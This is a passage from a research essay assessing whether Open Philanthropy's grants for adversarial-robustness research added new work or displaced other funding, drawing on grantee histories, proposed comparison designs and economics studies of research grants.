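The younger grantees had less funding of their own, but they had already worked on the subject. Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training while on a Google fellowship for doctoral students. In 2018, as first author of another paper, he argued that robust models need much more training data than ordinary ones, a result that prompted Carmon's experiments with unlabelled pictures. Open Philanthropy described its grant to him at the University of Washington as support for "early-career research". By then he had shown that he could do the research, and he needed money to hire a group.

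New professors in the United States usually get some start-up money from their university, and Schmidt could have spent his on adversarial robustness. But in 2018 he and three colleagues had also studied whether image classifiers still work on new pictures of the same kind, with no attacker involved. A grant for adversarial robustness may have steered him away from that line of research.

The idea of a "first grant" is hard to apply to Aditi Raghunathan. As a doctoral student at Stanford, she was the lead author of both papers on semidefinite certificates, and by 2019 she had fellowships from Google and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had therefore already helped to train her when it supported her in August 2021 and later funded her research at Carnegie Mellon. The later awards alone may have had little effect, because by then she was a successful specialist with a good chance of winning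 other grants. Open Philanthropy's effect over her whole career could be larger, but Google was also willing to pay for her doctorate, so even the fellowship may have replaced other funding.

Cihang Xie had been working on defences since at least 2018, when he and his co-authors proposed resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues got round this defence and six others, and they thanked him for discussing it with them. He kept working on the subject and received his first award from Open Philanthropy in January 2021. The second award paid for two graduate students, who can be a large part of a new laboratory. American universities often pay doctoral students to teach when no grant is available, so the two students might still have been there without the award, but with less time for research.

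Robin Jia had studied attacks on language systems as a doctoral student at Stanford. In a 2017 paper, he and Percy Liang added misleading sentences to passages of text and showed that reading-comprehension programs then gave wrong answers. Good Ventures says his August 2021 grant was for research on both adversarial robustness and "out-of-distribution generalization", meaning performance on data unlike the training data. GARD focused on images, audio and video, so it would have been a poor alternative source of funding for someone who worked on text. The remaining alternatives were NSF and the companies, and by 2021 companies had a strong commercial interest in language models.

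Grants to these four probably displaced less money than grants to Mądry or Kolter. They may also have come at a more important time, because a new laboratory needs papers to win its next grant, and students who don't join in the first year or two can't contribute to those papers. But all four had already published on robustness. The foundation can claim to have helped them continue or expand that work, though there is no sign in the record that it brought any of them into the subject.

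### What the record after the awards would have to show

All eight papers in the table first appeared before January 2021, so they cover the years before the dated awards. A count of the robustness papers from 2021 to 2026 in which grantees thank Open Philanthropy would show that the grantees used the money for its stated purpose, but it could not measure what the money added. Researchers who didn't get a grant can't thank the foundation for one, so the comparison group would always score zero.

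The outcome to measure is the number of robustness papers a grantee wrote in those years, whoever paid for them. Three other counts would help separate the possible effects. If robustness papers increased but the laboratory's total output did not, the grant probably drew people from other subjects. If the grantee began to thank fewer other funders in robustness papers, that would suggest the grant replaced other funding. If the number of doctoral students rose soon after the award and stayed up, the grant probably paid for people the laboratory could not otherwise have hired.

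Even these counts would be misleading without a comparison group. Young professors publish more as their first students gain experience, and the whole field was growing. Open Philanthropy also looked for researchers whose careers were already advancing, so its grantees would probably have published more even without the grants.

### A matched comparison

The best comparison group would be the researchers Open Philanthropy turned down, but the foundation would need to release their names, the dates and the staff's ratings at the time, at least to an independent researcher. The ratings matter because those it turned down may have been weaker candidates. For most of these grants it seems to have approached or assessed people one at a time, so it may have turned down few researchers.

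Without them, an investigator could match each grantee with a similar researcher who had no money from the foundation. Good matches would have finished their doctorates at about the same time, worked at comparable universities, and published about as much on robustness in the previous three years with about as much other funding. A difference-in-differences estimate then compares the two groups' changes:

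effect = (G₂ − G₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where G₁ and G₂ are the grantees' average number of robustness papers a year before and after the award, and C₁ and C₂ are the averages for the matched researchers over the same years. To take invented numbers, suppose grantees went from three papers a year to five and their matches from three to four and a half. The simple before-and-after comparison gives an increase of two papers. The difference in differences is only half a paper, because the matched researchers gained one and a half without the foundation's help.

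The method assumes that, without the grants, both groups would have changed by the same amount. An investigator can check whether they were changing at the same rate before the grants, but the foundation's staff may have chosen grantees well for reasons that don't appear in earlier papers, such as a promising unpublished idea. The estimate of the grants' effect would then be too high.

The estimate would be too low if the grants also helped the comparison group. Researchers in this field often collaborate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, and the four authors worked at Stanford, Google, Tübingen and MIT. Three of them, Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Mądry, had support from Open Philanthropy at some point. A matched researcher who wrote a paper with any of the three could benefit from the foundation's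 money without receiving a grant.

### Why there are too few grantees

The sixteen awards went to fourteen people. To see how little that allows, suppose that changes in output vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of two papers a year. This figure is invented, but some groups double in size over a few years and others drop the subject altogether. With fourteen grantees and fourteen matches, the standard error of the estimate is

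2 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.76 papers a year.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 2.1 papers a year. A typical grant paid for about two students. If each wrote one robustness paper a year, the grant would add only two papers a year even if none of it replaced other money. If 60% of the grant replaced other money, and that money went to other subjects, the grant would add 0.8 papers a year. The study would have less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect of that size. Its 95% confidence interval would extend about one and a half papers either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.8 would be compatible both with the grant adding no papers and with it replacing no other money.

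Adding more matches for each grantee helps only a little. Even with unlimited matches, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be 1.5 papers a year. Detecting an effect of 0.8 papers a year with one match per grantee would take about a hundred grantees.

The fourteen are also less independent than they look. Schmidt's 2018 paper on training data had five authors, four of whom later had grants from the list: Schmidt, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and Mądry. Raghunathan and Jia both came from Liang's group at Stanford. If one of these groups lost interest in robustness, several grantees' output would fall together, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formula gives. Mądry's $1.43 million grant also makes it hard to weight the researchers. Weighting them by money would make the analysis depend heavily on his laboratory, while ignoring the amounts would treat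 his grant like one of $200,000.

Most of the younger grantees have no usable "before" period. They wrote their earlier papers in someone else's laboratory, with someone else's students and computers, so the change after the award would mix the effect of the grant with that of becoming a professor. An investigator could instead compare them with other new professors after the award, but unlike a before-and-after comparison, this would not guard against differences in ability.

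That leaves about six grantees who already ran groups: Mądry, Kolter, Wagner, Hein, Dawn Song and Matthias Bethge. With six pairs, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect rises to about 3.2 papers a year. None of their grant notices includes a date, so an outsider couldn't tell which papers came before the award. The universities could supply the dates, but the number of grantees would still be small.

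Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals on technical AI safety would be a better subject for this kind of study. The foundation invited applications, so it should have a list of unsuccessful applicants as well as winners. If the planned $40 million went out in awards averaging $400,000, about a hundred applicants would have won. Their work would cover many subjects besides adversarial machine learning, so the study would measure the effect of the foundation's safety grants in general. The foundation could make such a study possible by keeping the reviewers' scores and asking every applicant for a list of publications and funders a few years later.

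## Natural experiments on research grants in other fields

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, has long kept the records an outsider would want from Open Philanthropy: who applied, how reviewers scored them, and who was turned down. Economists have used these and similar records to study natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident decides who gets money, and researchers compare otherwise similar people who did and did not get it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and biology, and some of it applies poorly to adversarial robustness, but it is still better than any measurement available for that field.

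### Just above and just below the funding line

Reviewers at NIH score each proposal, and the agency broadly funds the best ones until the money runs out. Proposals that barely win funding are hardly better than those that barely miss it, since one kinder reviewer could have reversed the outcome. A method called regression discontinuity compares these two groups of applicants. If the narrowly funded group later writes more papers, the grants are probably the reason, because little else about the applicants changes abruptly at the funding cutoff.

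The line is not perfectly sharp. Officials sometimes fund a proposal below it or pass over one above it, and a rejected applicant can try again. Economists allow for this by dividing the jump in papers by the jump in the chance of getting a grant:

effect of a grant = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (D₁ − D₀),

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the average numbers of papers that applicants just above and just below the line go on to write, and D₁ and D₀ are the shares of each group that get a grant. To take invented numbers, suppose the averages are 14.6 and 14.0 papers, and the shares are 80% and 20%. The effect is 0.6 divided by 0.6, or one paper.

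Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. That implies applicants would have published about 14 papers without the grant. An ordinary regression, which adjusts for measured differences between applicants, gave the same small effect.

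Jacob and Lefgren suggest a less gloomy explanation for the seemingly poor return of one paper for $1.7 million. They propose that scientists compete for money from several funders, so those who lose an NIH grant move to another source. The losers then do much of the same work with other funding, which shrinks the gap between them and the winners.

We can't tell from the size of the gap how much money the unsuccessful applicants replaced, because the NIH estimate fits a large displaced share as well as a small one. Let b be the number of papers a grant would add if unsuccessful applicants found no other money, and let s again be the displaced share. The measured effect is roughly b × (1 − s). If b is 5, an effect of one paper means that s is 0.8. If b is only 1.25, because a busy laboratory gets little from extra money, the same effect means that s is 0.2.

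The smaller estimate is right for one laboratory, because a laboratory that would have found the money elsewhere gained little from the grant. But it is probably too low for medical research as a whole. If a rejected NIH applicant wins a charity's grant instead, another applicant to that charity probably goes without, and the comparison at the NIH funding line doesn't count the papers this other applicant would have written. Similarly, money freed by a robustness grant can still pay for robustness research elsewhere.

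Regression discontinuity also measures the effect of funding only for applicants near the cutoff, and it requires a funder that mostly follows its own scores. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of a prestigious NIH training programme for postdoctoral researchers, warns that the method doesn't suit many science funding systems, including those where staff have discretion over awards. It would suit Open Philanthropy's robustness grants even less, since staff picked the researchers individually and published no scores.

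*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) used the same method and found a much larger effect among scientists who had almost no other funding. It studied grants of about $500 that the financier George Soros gave to more than 28,000 scientists shortly after the Soviet Union broke up and state research funding collapsed. Scientists needed a minimum number of publications to qualify, so the study could compare those just above and just below the cutoff. Near the cutoff, a grant more than doubled a scientist's later publications and kept people in science who would otherwise have left. In percentage terms, a few hundred dollars had a far larger effect there than $1.7 million did at NIH. The two settings differ in nearly every respect, but the availability of other funding is an obvious possible explanation for much of the difference.

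### First awards to young researchers

Several of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants went to people setting up their first laboratory, while the typical NIH applicant in Jacob and Lefgren's sample was probably further along in their career. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) followed a more comparable group, people who applied to Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016 for their first grant as a project leader. Of 2,030 applicants, 859 reached the final board, which funded 408 and rejected 451.

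Stavropoulou and Viney gave each person in the sample a statistical weight, instead of using the funding line, so that winners and losers matched on age, earlier research income, past applications, publications and several other traits. This weighting can correct only for recorded traits, so if the board spotted talent that past papers did not reveal, the award would look more useful than it was.

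Even so, the award had no detectable effect on the number of papers. The estimate was almost exactly zero, and its 95% confidence interval excludes an effect larger than about a seventh of a standard deviation in either direction. Citations did not rise overall either. Total research income rose by 0.6 standard deviations, and income the researcher held as project leader rose by 1.2.

Of the 451 rejected finalists, 45 (10%) won an early-career award from another funder. This is one of the few direct counts of replacement funding in this literature. The true share was probably higher, because Stavropoulou and Viney had no information on the schemes of two other large British funders, the Wellcome Trust and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. They left the 45 out of their main comparison, which should have made the award look more useful because these applicants were known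 to have found a substitute, but they still found no effect on papers.

A rejected applicant can keep publishing without winning any award, for instance as an employee in a senior scientist's laboratory. Someone still pays for that work, but the funding would not appear in a list of rival fellowships. A machine learning graduate student who is paid to teach is in a similar position. Counting only replacement awards therefore understates how much other funding a grant displaces.

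Women were the only group that seemed to gain scientifically. Successful female applicants had more citations than unsuccessful ones, by 0.155 on the study's scale (confidence interval 0.042 to 0.268). For men the estimate was −0.053 (−0.259 to 0.152). The difference between the sexes falls just short of the usual 5% significance level, by a rough calculation from these figures, so it deserves another study before a funder acts on it.

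Evidence from other countries is similar. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compares winners and losers of Russian grants in medicine and finds no effect on articles, citations or completed doctorates. Pooling that result with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, which the author attributes to the winners having been more productive before the grants and continuing to mature as scientists.

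The rise in later income may be crowding in for the individual researcher. An early award makes the next panel more confident, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. But when a panel has a fixed budget, funding one applicant means turning down another. If Open Philanthropy's support helped a young professor win an NSF grant for robustness, robustness research gained only if the grant would otherwise have gone to another subject.

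### Long grants with few conditions

A foundation's grant might change the work a laboratory does even if it replaced an equal sum from the government. The formula for net additions doesn't capture this change because it includes only dollar amounts. The best-known evidence on this comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American organisation that supports selected biologists for years at a time and gives them great freedom.

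In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. NIH grants have shorter review cycles, set out in advance what the scientist will do, and are harder to renew after a failure. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the sample had 73 life scientists the institute chose in 1993, 1994 and 1995. One comparison group had 393 winners of early-career prizes, and another had 92 scientists who held an unusually generous NIH award for promising projects. The economists tracked everyone's work through 2006.

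They weighted the groups to make them alike, then compared how each group's output changed (difference-in-differences). The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. They also began using new keywords for their research, which suggests that they moved into topics that were new to them.

This is a weaker natural experiment than one based on a funding line, because the institute may be good at choosing scientists who are about to do important work. The study also can't fully separate the effect of fewer conditions from the effect of more money, since investigators may have both. 73 people is also a small group for measuring something as rare as a very highly cited paper.

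Like Howard Hughes funding, Open Philanthropy's robustness grants apparently came without milestones, but their three-year length was closer to that of an ordinary NIH grant. A professor who must start looking for the next grant in the second year can't risk much early failure. The comparison is most useful for researchers like Mądry or Kolter, who could have had government money instead. If Open Philanthropy's grant took the place of a DARPA contract that required quarterly reports and numerical goals, the laboratory may have done more adventurous work with the same number of students. The Howard Hughes result makes that plausible, though it probably overstates the effect of a three-year grant.

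### The price of changing a scientist's subject

Many targeted grants are meant to move researchers from one subject to another. Most NIH competitions let scientists choose what to propose, but the agency also sets money aside for one-time calls on a particular disease, population or method. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) explains that NIH and most other agencies have long assumed that scientists will adjust their research in response, but that nobody knew whether they did or at what cost.

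In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used scientists' decisions to enter these targeted competitions to estimate how much extra money would make up for having to change research direction. Each call usually offers $2 million to $3 million in total. Myers compared the text of a call with a scientist's earlier work to judge how far the scientist would have to move. Both money and similarity affected who applied, but a chart featured by the American Economic Association shows that similarity mattered much more, with scientists mostly applying for money to do work close to what they already did.

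According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies initial funding of about $330,000 a year. A typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant supplied $110,000 a year, about a ninth of that extra $1 million.

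Steering a machine learning researcher into robustness probably cost well below that $1 million a year. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, instruments and technicians, while someone who studies image classifiers can begin attacking them with the same computers. Mądry and his co-authors moved into adversarial training partly on older NSF money. An applicant to an NIH call must also write a proposal that may fail, whereas a foundation that approaches a professor directly spares them most of that effort.

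A low cost of changing subject does little to show that philanthropists added to robustness research, however, because interested professors could then move without help, and many did. If the cost is high, $110,000 a year was too little to bring in an established professor. Grants work best at redirecting research between these extremes, when they go to people who are undecided or not yet settled in a subject. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has little to abandon, so a fellowship may change the direction of a career for a fraction of what it would cost to redirect the student's supervisor. Because researchers tend to stay with their old subjects, paying a robustness researcher to stay in robustness is easy but often unnecessary.

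Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. The earlier version of the paper estimated the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. Neither estimate includes the social value of the chosen subject, which is the main reason a safety funder would target grants.

### Does one funder's money attract another's?

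The studies of individual applicants can't show whether a grant leads other funders to spend more in total. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, looked for this effect in university departments. They used data from 2010 to 2014 from an NSF survey that records how much each field at each American university spent from each funding source. Their sample covers 3,460 departments, or their near equivalents, at 266 universities, which together accounted for about 91% of the federal research money in the survey.

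The study tested whether departments whose federal funding rose also received more from other sources. A simple correlation would be misleading, because good departments attract funders of all kinds. The study therefore looked at changes within each department. It used the department's funding in earlier years to predict those changes, to reduce the risk that money from other funders was causing the changes in federal funding.

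| Other source | Change when federal funding rises 1% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 0.468% | 0.32% to 0.62% |
| Non-profit organisations | 0.411% | 0.27% to 0.55% |
| State and local government | 0.217% | 0.07% to 0.37% |

All three estimates are positive, so there is no sign that federal money drove the other funders away. The effects are much smaller in dollars than in percentages because the federal government supplied 63% of these universities' research money, while each of the other three sources supplied 5% to 6%. An extra federal dollar is associated with about 10 cents more from the three combined in the same year. The estimates also imply that funding depends partly on the previous year's level, so a permanent increase would eventually bring in about 18 cents per federal dollar.

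The results for computer science are mixed. Lanahan and colleagues found that federal funding had no robust effect on funding from any other source for mathematics and computer science together. But in the top quarter of departments by research spending, which probably includes most of the American universities on Open Philanthropy's list, the estimates were the largest in the study. A 1% increase in federal funding raised industry funding by an estimated 1.21% and non-profit funding by 1.06%. Lanahan and colleagues describe this as more than a one-to-one return on federal funding, but that is true only in percentage terms. Federal money made up 74% of funding for mathematics and computer science, and the universities' own money made up 16%. All other funders provided the remaining 10%, so if the top departments had a similar mix, an extra federal dollar brought in at most 16 cents from them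 in the first year.

Lanahan and colleagues say they do not claim to have shown causation. Their model failed a standard test of whether past funding is a valid predictor, although the test is unreliable with as many predictors as they had. A new professor's arrival can also increase every kind of funding a department receives that year. When Chaowei Xiao took his robustness grant to Wisconsin, for example, any federal awards he brought would have appeared in the department's accounts at the same time, although neither caused the other.

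Another problem is that some departments had no money from a given source. For non-profit funding, this was true of 30% of the observations. Lanahan and colleagues used logarithms and entered these cases as zero, so a department's first gift of $100,000 counts about seventeen times as much as the doubling of an existing gift. A few first gifts could therefore strongly influence the result, and the conversion into cents is only approximate.

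Earlier studies found larger increases in other funding. Lanahan and colleagues cite one in which each federal dollar for basic research led to 62 cents from industry. NBER's *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D* summarises a life sciences study in which each federal dollar brought in 33 cents of other money. The increase was greater at lower-ranked universities and those with little past funding, perhaps because outsiders learn more when a little-known laboratory wins a federal competition than when a famous one does. In later years the pattern partly reversed, and at research-intensive universities other money tended to replace federal money.

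All these figures measure how private donors followed the government, whereas philanthropists would like to claim that the government followed them. Companies can learn something from the decisions of federal review panels, which have expert reviewers and formal scores, but a panel with its own reviewers has less reason to learn from a foundation's choice. The nearest evidence is a less prominent result from Lanahan and colleagues, in which a 1% rise in non-profit funding went with rises of 0.03% in industry funding and 0.04% in state and local funding. Since the three sources are about the same size, this comes to roughly 3 or 4 cents from each of the other two for every non-profit dollar. The study did not estimate the effect of non-profit money on federal money, which would have been the most useful figure for the robustness grants.

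### When federal money disappears

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, giving as one reason that companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) opens with this case. The government was unusually explicit in citing private funding as a reason to withdraw its own, though a government that wants to save money may cite any convenient reason.

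Babina and colleagues then studied what happens to researchers after such cuts. They had records of every grant, and every employee paid from one, at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They found 61 narrow federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. Because the money came back, the cuts probably reflected politics or budget accidents rather than a loss of interest in the science. They compared about 1,300 people who got most of their funding from one of these programmes with 16,700 whose main programmes had no large cut.

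The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields with any private funding, private money rose by 29%, which by an approximate calculation replaced roughly a fifth of the lost federal money. On average, researchers had about 80% of their funding from the federal government and 13% from private sources. For someone who started with $100, a 29% rise in private money adds nearly $4. If the total still fell by $14, federal money must have fallen by about $18.

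That fifth is a rare estimate of displacement in dollars, but it comes from an unusual situation. Everyone who depended on a programme lost money and looked for replacements at the same time. One professor who fails to get a foundation grant would face less competition for replacement money, so the share replaced could be much higher. Babina and colleagues also count companies and non-profits together as private funders, and the two may respond differently.

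The cuts reduced publications by about 15%, close to the fall in funding, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and better cited than average. If output moves roughly in line with funding, the small effect of NIH grants is more likely to mean that rejected applicants found other funds than that the money was useless. The comparison isn't clean, because the affected researchers also shifted towards company money, and Babina and colleagues think this shift explains their results more than the fall in total funding does. Companies often claim rights over the research they fund, and patenting roughly doubled after the cuts. The publication data also come from a biomedical database, so they are weak evidence about computer science papers.

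All of the effects came from researchers who had not recently won an award when the cut came. Recent winners could continue for a few years without new money. This is probably the study's most useful result for judging robustness grants, because it suggests looking at when a researcher's existing awards ran out as well as how many there were.

Economists can also study the early termination of many US federal grants in 2025. The effects will be harder to interpret than those of the older cuts because officials singled out many grants by subject, so researchers who lost money differ from those who kept it. The terminations could still show directly how often foundations and companies fund projects that lost federal grants.

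### An established professor and a new one

These studies' findings on displacement differ partly because the people studied had very different alternatives to the grant. The table matches each study to the robustness grantee most like its subjects and gives the likely error from applying the study's result directly to that grantee.

| Evidence | Closest robustness grantee | Likely error in the displaced share |
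|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren, NIH grants | Professor with several funders | Too low, because borderline applicants find other money less easily than stars |
| Stavropoulou and Viney, first British awards | New professor | Too low if taken from the 10% who won another award, because other support went uncounted |
| Babina and colleagues, federal cuts | Anyone whose last award is running out | Too low, because many people sought replacements at once |
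| Ganguli, Soviet grants | None, though a researcher with no other funder comes nearest | Far too low, because there was almost no other money |

All four errors run in the same direction, mostly because the grantees were well-regarded specialists in a subject that NSF and rich companies wanted to support. Two considerations point in the opposite direction. A young robustness researcher outside the largest universities may have had only NSF and an occasional company gift, whereas a borderline NIH applicant has one dominant funder and an established set of charities. Also, even a well-funded machine-learning laboratory could often use extra money to take on more students.

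For a professor such as Mądry, the NIH result is the best guide available, and it suggests that most of the grant's apparent output would have existed anyway. Estimating the displaced share requires two further guesses. The first is that papers rise in proportion to funding, so a 7% rise in papers reflects a 7% rise in money. The second is the size of the NIH grant relative to the funding the laboratory would otherwise have had. If it was a quarter, a grant that displaced no other money would have raised papers by 25%, so the displaced share is 1 − 7/25, or 72%. If it was half, the share is 86%. These figures would fall quickly if laboratories got less than proportional returns from extra money.

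The study of British awards covers researchers closer in career stage to a new professor, but it doesn't measure the outcomes that matter here. The awards' lack of effect on papers might mean that rejected applicants found support elsewhere, or that the effects of early awards appear too late for the study to detect. The results on federal cuts give more reason to expect that a grant adds research, since people without a recent award had the most to lose. A new professor with start-up money from the university is better placed than those people for the first two or three years. A robustness grant may therefore have added less in the professor's first year than in the fourth, unless the professor used it to hire students early and saved the university's money for later.

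The studies do not support a useful range for the share of the robustness grants that displaced other funding. The federal cuts suggest about a fifth, but lost funding was unusually hard to replace in those conditions. The NIH grants are consistent with more than four-fifths on plausible assumptions. Nothing in the evidence shows where between these figures a machine-learning laboratory would fall. Displacement was probably greater for professors with several current awards than for those with one or none, and the studies support this comparison better than any estimate of the share.

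Even a precise average would poorly predict the effect of a single grant. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a national survey of American researchers to infer how productive they believe they are from how much they would give up for more research inputs. It estimates that productivity is extremely unequal, and that directing the existing budget to the right people could be worth billions of dollars. A funder good at spotting productive researchers could then achieve far more than the average study suggests, but only if it found them before NSF and the companies did, which is harder than recognising the lead author of a famous paper.

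## What funders, grantees and critics say

Funders and recipients of the robustness grants know things that budgets and lists of papers don't show, such as whether a professor had another offer or a student was about to leave. They also have reasons to view the grants favorably. Open Philanthropy has explained at some length why it supports academic research on AI safety, but it has published little about what its robustness grants changed, and the grantees appear to have published even less. Critics have mostly questioned robustness research in general, without discussing particular grants.

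### Was the subject neglected?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, picks causes partly by how little money and attention they get from others. Its 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* named Elon Musk, who had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and a few small institutes as the others working on the problem.

In a May 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, called the cause "highly neglected in important respects". He accepted that AI research was a large and growing field with plenty of corporate money, but said most of that research was not about reducing potential risks. Elon Musk was turning his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He wrote that government funders were interested but seemed to be working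 "under heavy constraints". He concluded that Open Philanthropy's plans "wouldn't be redundant with those of other funders", but one of his reservations was that well-funded AI companies might end up covering every useful angle and make the foundation's work superfluous.

Karnofsky was writing about the whole cause. His examples of useful technical work included making models robust to large changes in their inputs, but he did not mention adversarial examples. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who handled many of the early grants, mentioned them a year later in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He showed the audience the altered panda and called adversarial examples a "really hot topic" in machine learning. He then said that the neglectedness of the wider cause "still looks really high".

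Both statements can be true, because a researcher can study adversarial examples without any interest in advanced AI. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), a study of the field's values by four researchers, offers a way to check. Of the 1,918 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2020, it identifies 91 about attacks on models or defences against them and records who paid for each.

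| Source of funding | Papers | Share of the 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, other than military | 60 | 66% |
| Military | 32 | 35% |
| Industry | 28 | 31% |
| Non-profit organisations and others | 9 | 10% |
| Academic fellowships | 7 | 8% |
| Not specified | 8 | 9% |
| No outside funding | 2 | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers had several funders. The non-profit row includes charities with no interest in advanced AI, so safety philanthropy probably supported fewer than nine of these papers, unless some of its fellowships are in the row below. All of this research came before the first dated award on the list of sixteen, so robustness was clearly not a neglected subject by the time Open Philanthropy made those awards.

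The study also supports Dewey's view of the wider cause. The conference had asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work, and 88 of the 91 papers included a statement. Only 36 gave a specific application, and most of those were about self-driving cars or health care. Sixty-two treated robustness as a goal in itself. It seems that few of these researchers worked on robustness because they worried about far more capable systems.

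The neglect of AI risk is therefore a good argument for a robustness grant only if the grant changed which questions people studied. It does little to justify paying for another defence against faint noise on photographs, since governments were already funding that work. The foundation has continued to describe the wider cause as short of money, for example in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), but that doesn't show that robustness research was short of money.

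### What Open Philanthropy expected from its grants

*Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) is Open Philanthropy's fullest explanation of a grant that included robustness. Liang was to receive $1,337,600 over four years from July 2017, to pay for about three graduate students and a fifth of his own research time. His list of possible topics began with robustness to attacks. It also included checking that machine-learning software does what its designers specified, getting models to flag uncertain predictions, and giving them goals in ordinary language.

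The earlier count of sixteen grants excludes this one because it covers several subjects. The grant probably paid for part of Liang, Raghunathan and Steinhardt's 2018 paper on certified defences, whose acknowledgements include thanks to Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy made this and similar grants to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems, and establish AI safety as a field. It had paid Liang $25,000 to spend time discussing his plans, and still disagreed with him about which problems were the most promising. It decided to leave the research agenda open and keep talking with him. Liang had once persuaded an initially sceptical Dewey that a line of research was useful.

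That was mild steering. Liang chose the topics, and his paper with Robin Jia on fooling reading-comprehension programs came out in the year the grant began, so he hardly needed the foundation to interest him in attacks. The money may have mattered more for the three students.

Open Philanthropy planned to check in every six months to ask how the research was going, whether the team's views or priorities had changed, and how else it could help. It would base renewal on Liang's results, his plans, and how well his group had brought students into the field. The published criteria did not include whether Stanford could have found the money elsewhere. The foundation later gave Liang's group another $1.5 million over three years, which suggests that it was pleased with the work but doesn't show that the work depended on its funding.

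In its other notices, Open Philanthropy made smaller claims about the effect of its money, or none. It called its $100,000 gift for Boneh and Tramèr "a small nudge" towards research it considered useful. According to the copy of the notice on Longterm Wiki, it expected the 2019 Berkeley grant to "allow" Steinhardt to fund students, which suggests he could not have funded as many without it. In the notice for Mądry's grant, the largest on the list, Open Philanthropy did not say what he would have done without the money.

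Dewey described the general strategy as field building. A research field needs professors who can take students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. He wanted to track the field's growth to learn which kinds of support were working. In robustness, a rising number of researchers would be weak evidence of the foundation's effect, because public agencies and companies were funding growth at the same time. The measure could work for a subject with almost no other funders.

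Funders also had a reason to support research that would have happened without them. Coefficient Giving explains in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it supported academic research partly because it was so uncertain about what would reduce the risk. A funder that uncertain may gain useful contacts and advice from a grant even if the grant displaces other money. Those gains could improve its later grants, but they would not count as robustness research.

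After the 2015 grant competition, Open Philanthropy published a review of which projects its contribution had been responsible for funding and whether the competition had made the field grow as much as it had hoped. It does not appear to have published a similar review of the robustness grants. Introducing a review of all the foundation's work, from global health to AI, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that its early grants were now old enough to show "material signs of our impact in the world". Because the remark covers all of that work, it is not evidence about the sixteen robustness grants in particular.

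### Asking the recipients

In 2017, Open Philanthropy reported that Liang expected to make progress that experiments could confirm, and that he thought the work might attract more and better researchers to the risks of advanced AI. This forecast is the closest thing to a robustness grantee's own account, but it comes from a page that the funder wrote and Stanford's staff reviewed.

Other funders have asked grantees what difference the money made. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research, and described the results in the online magazine Future (2021). The programme raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. In a survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% thought the grant had sped up their work by "a few months".

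Taken literally, these answers put the displaced share of the money at about a third or less. But the founders thought it "quite possible that most would have found some way to raise the money eventually", which would put the long-run displaced share above a half. Their best judgement was that Fast Grants had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. Gaining six months can save many lives in a pandemic, but it matters much less in a field where another group may publish a similar method within weeks, as with the two trainable certified defences.

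Recipients can overstate the effect of a grant without being dishonest. The funders asking them had given them money and might do so again. A scientist who would have done a smaller version of the project can truthfully answer that "the work in question" would not have happened. Recipients know which funders had refused them, but not which would have accepted them later or what rival researchers would have done. Both teams behind those certified defences could sincerely have said that their paper depended on a grant, but either paper alone would have given the field a method of this kind.

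A grantee's claim that work depended on a grant is more convincing when it includes a reason that an outsider can check. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* quotes Bell, a recipient whose team developed an experimental COVID-19 vaccine, as saying the work would have been impossible without the funding because "we couldn't use our funding for cancer research to do this". An outsider could check this against the terms of his cancer grants. The same claim from Mądry would need more support, because he had already used older NSF money for adversarial training.

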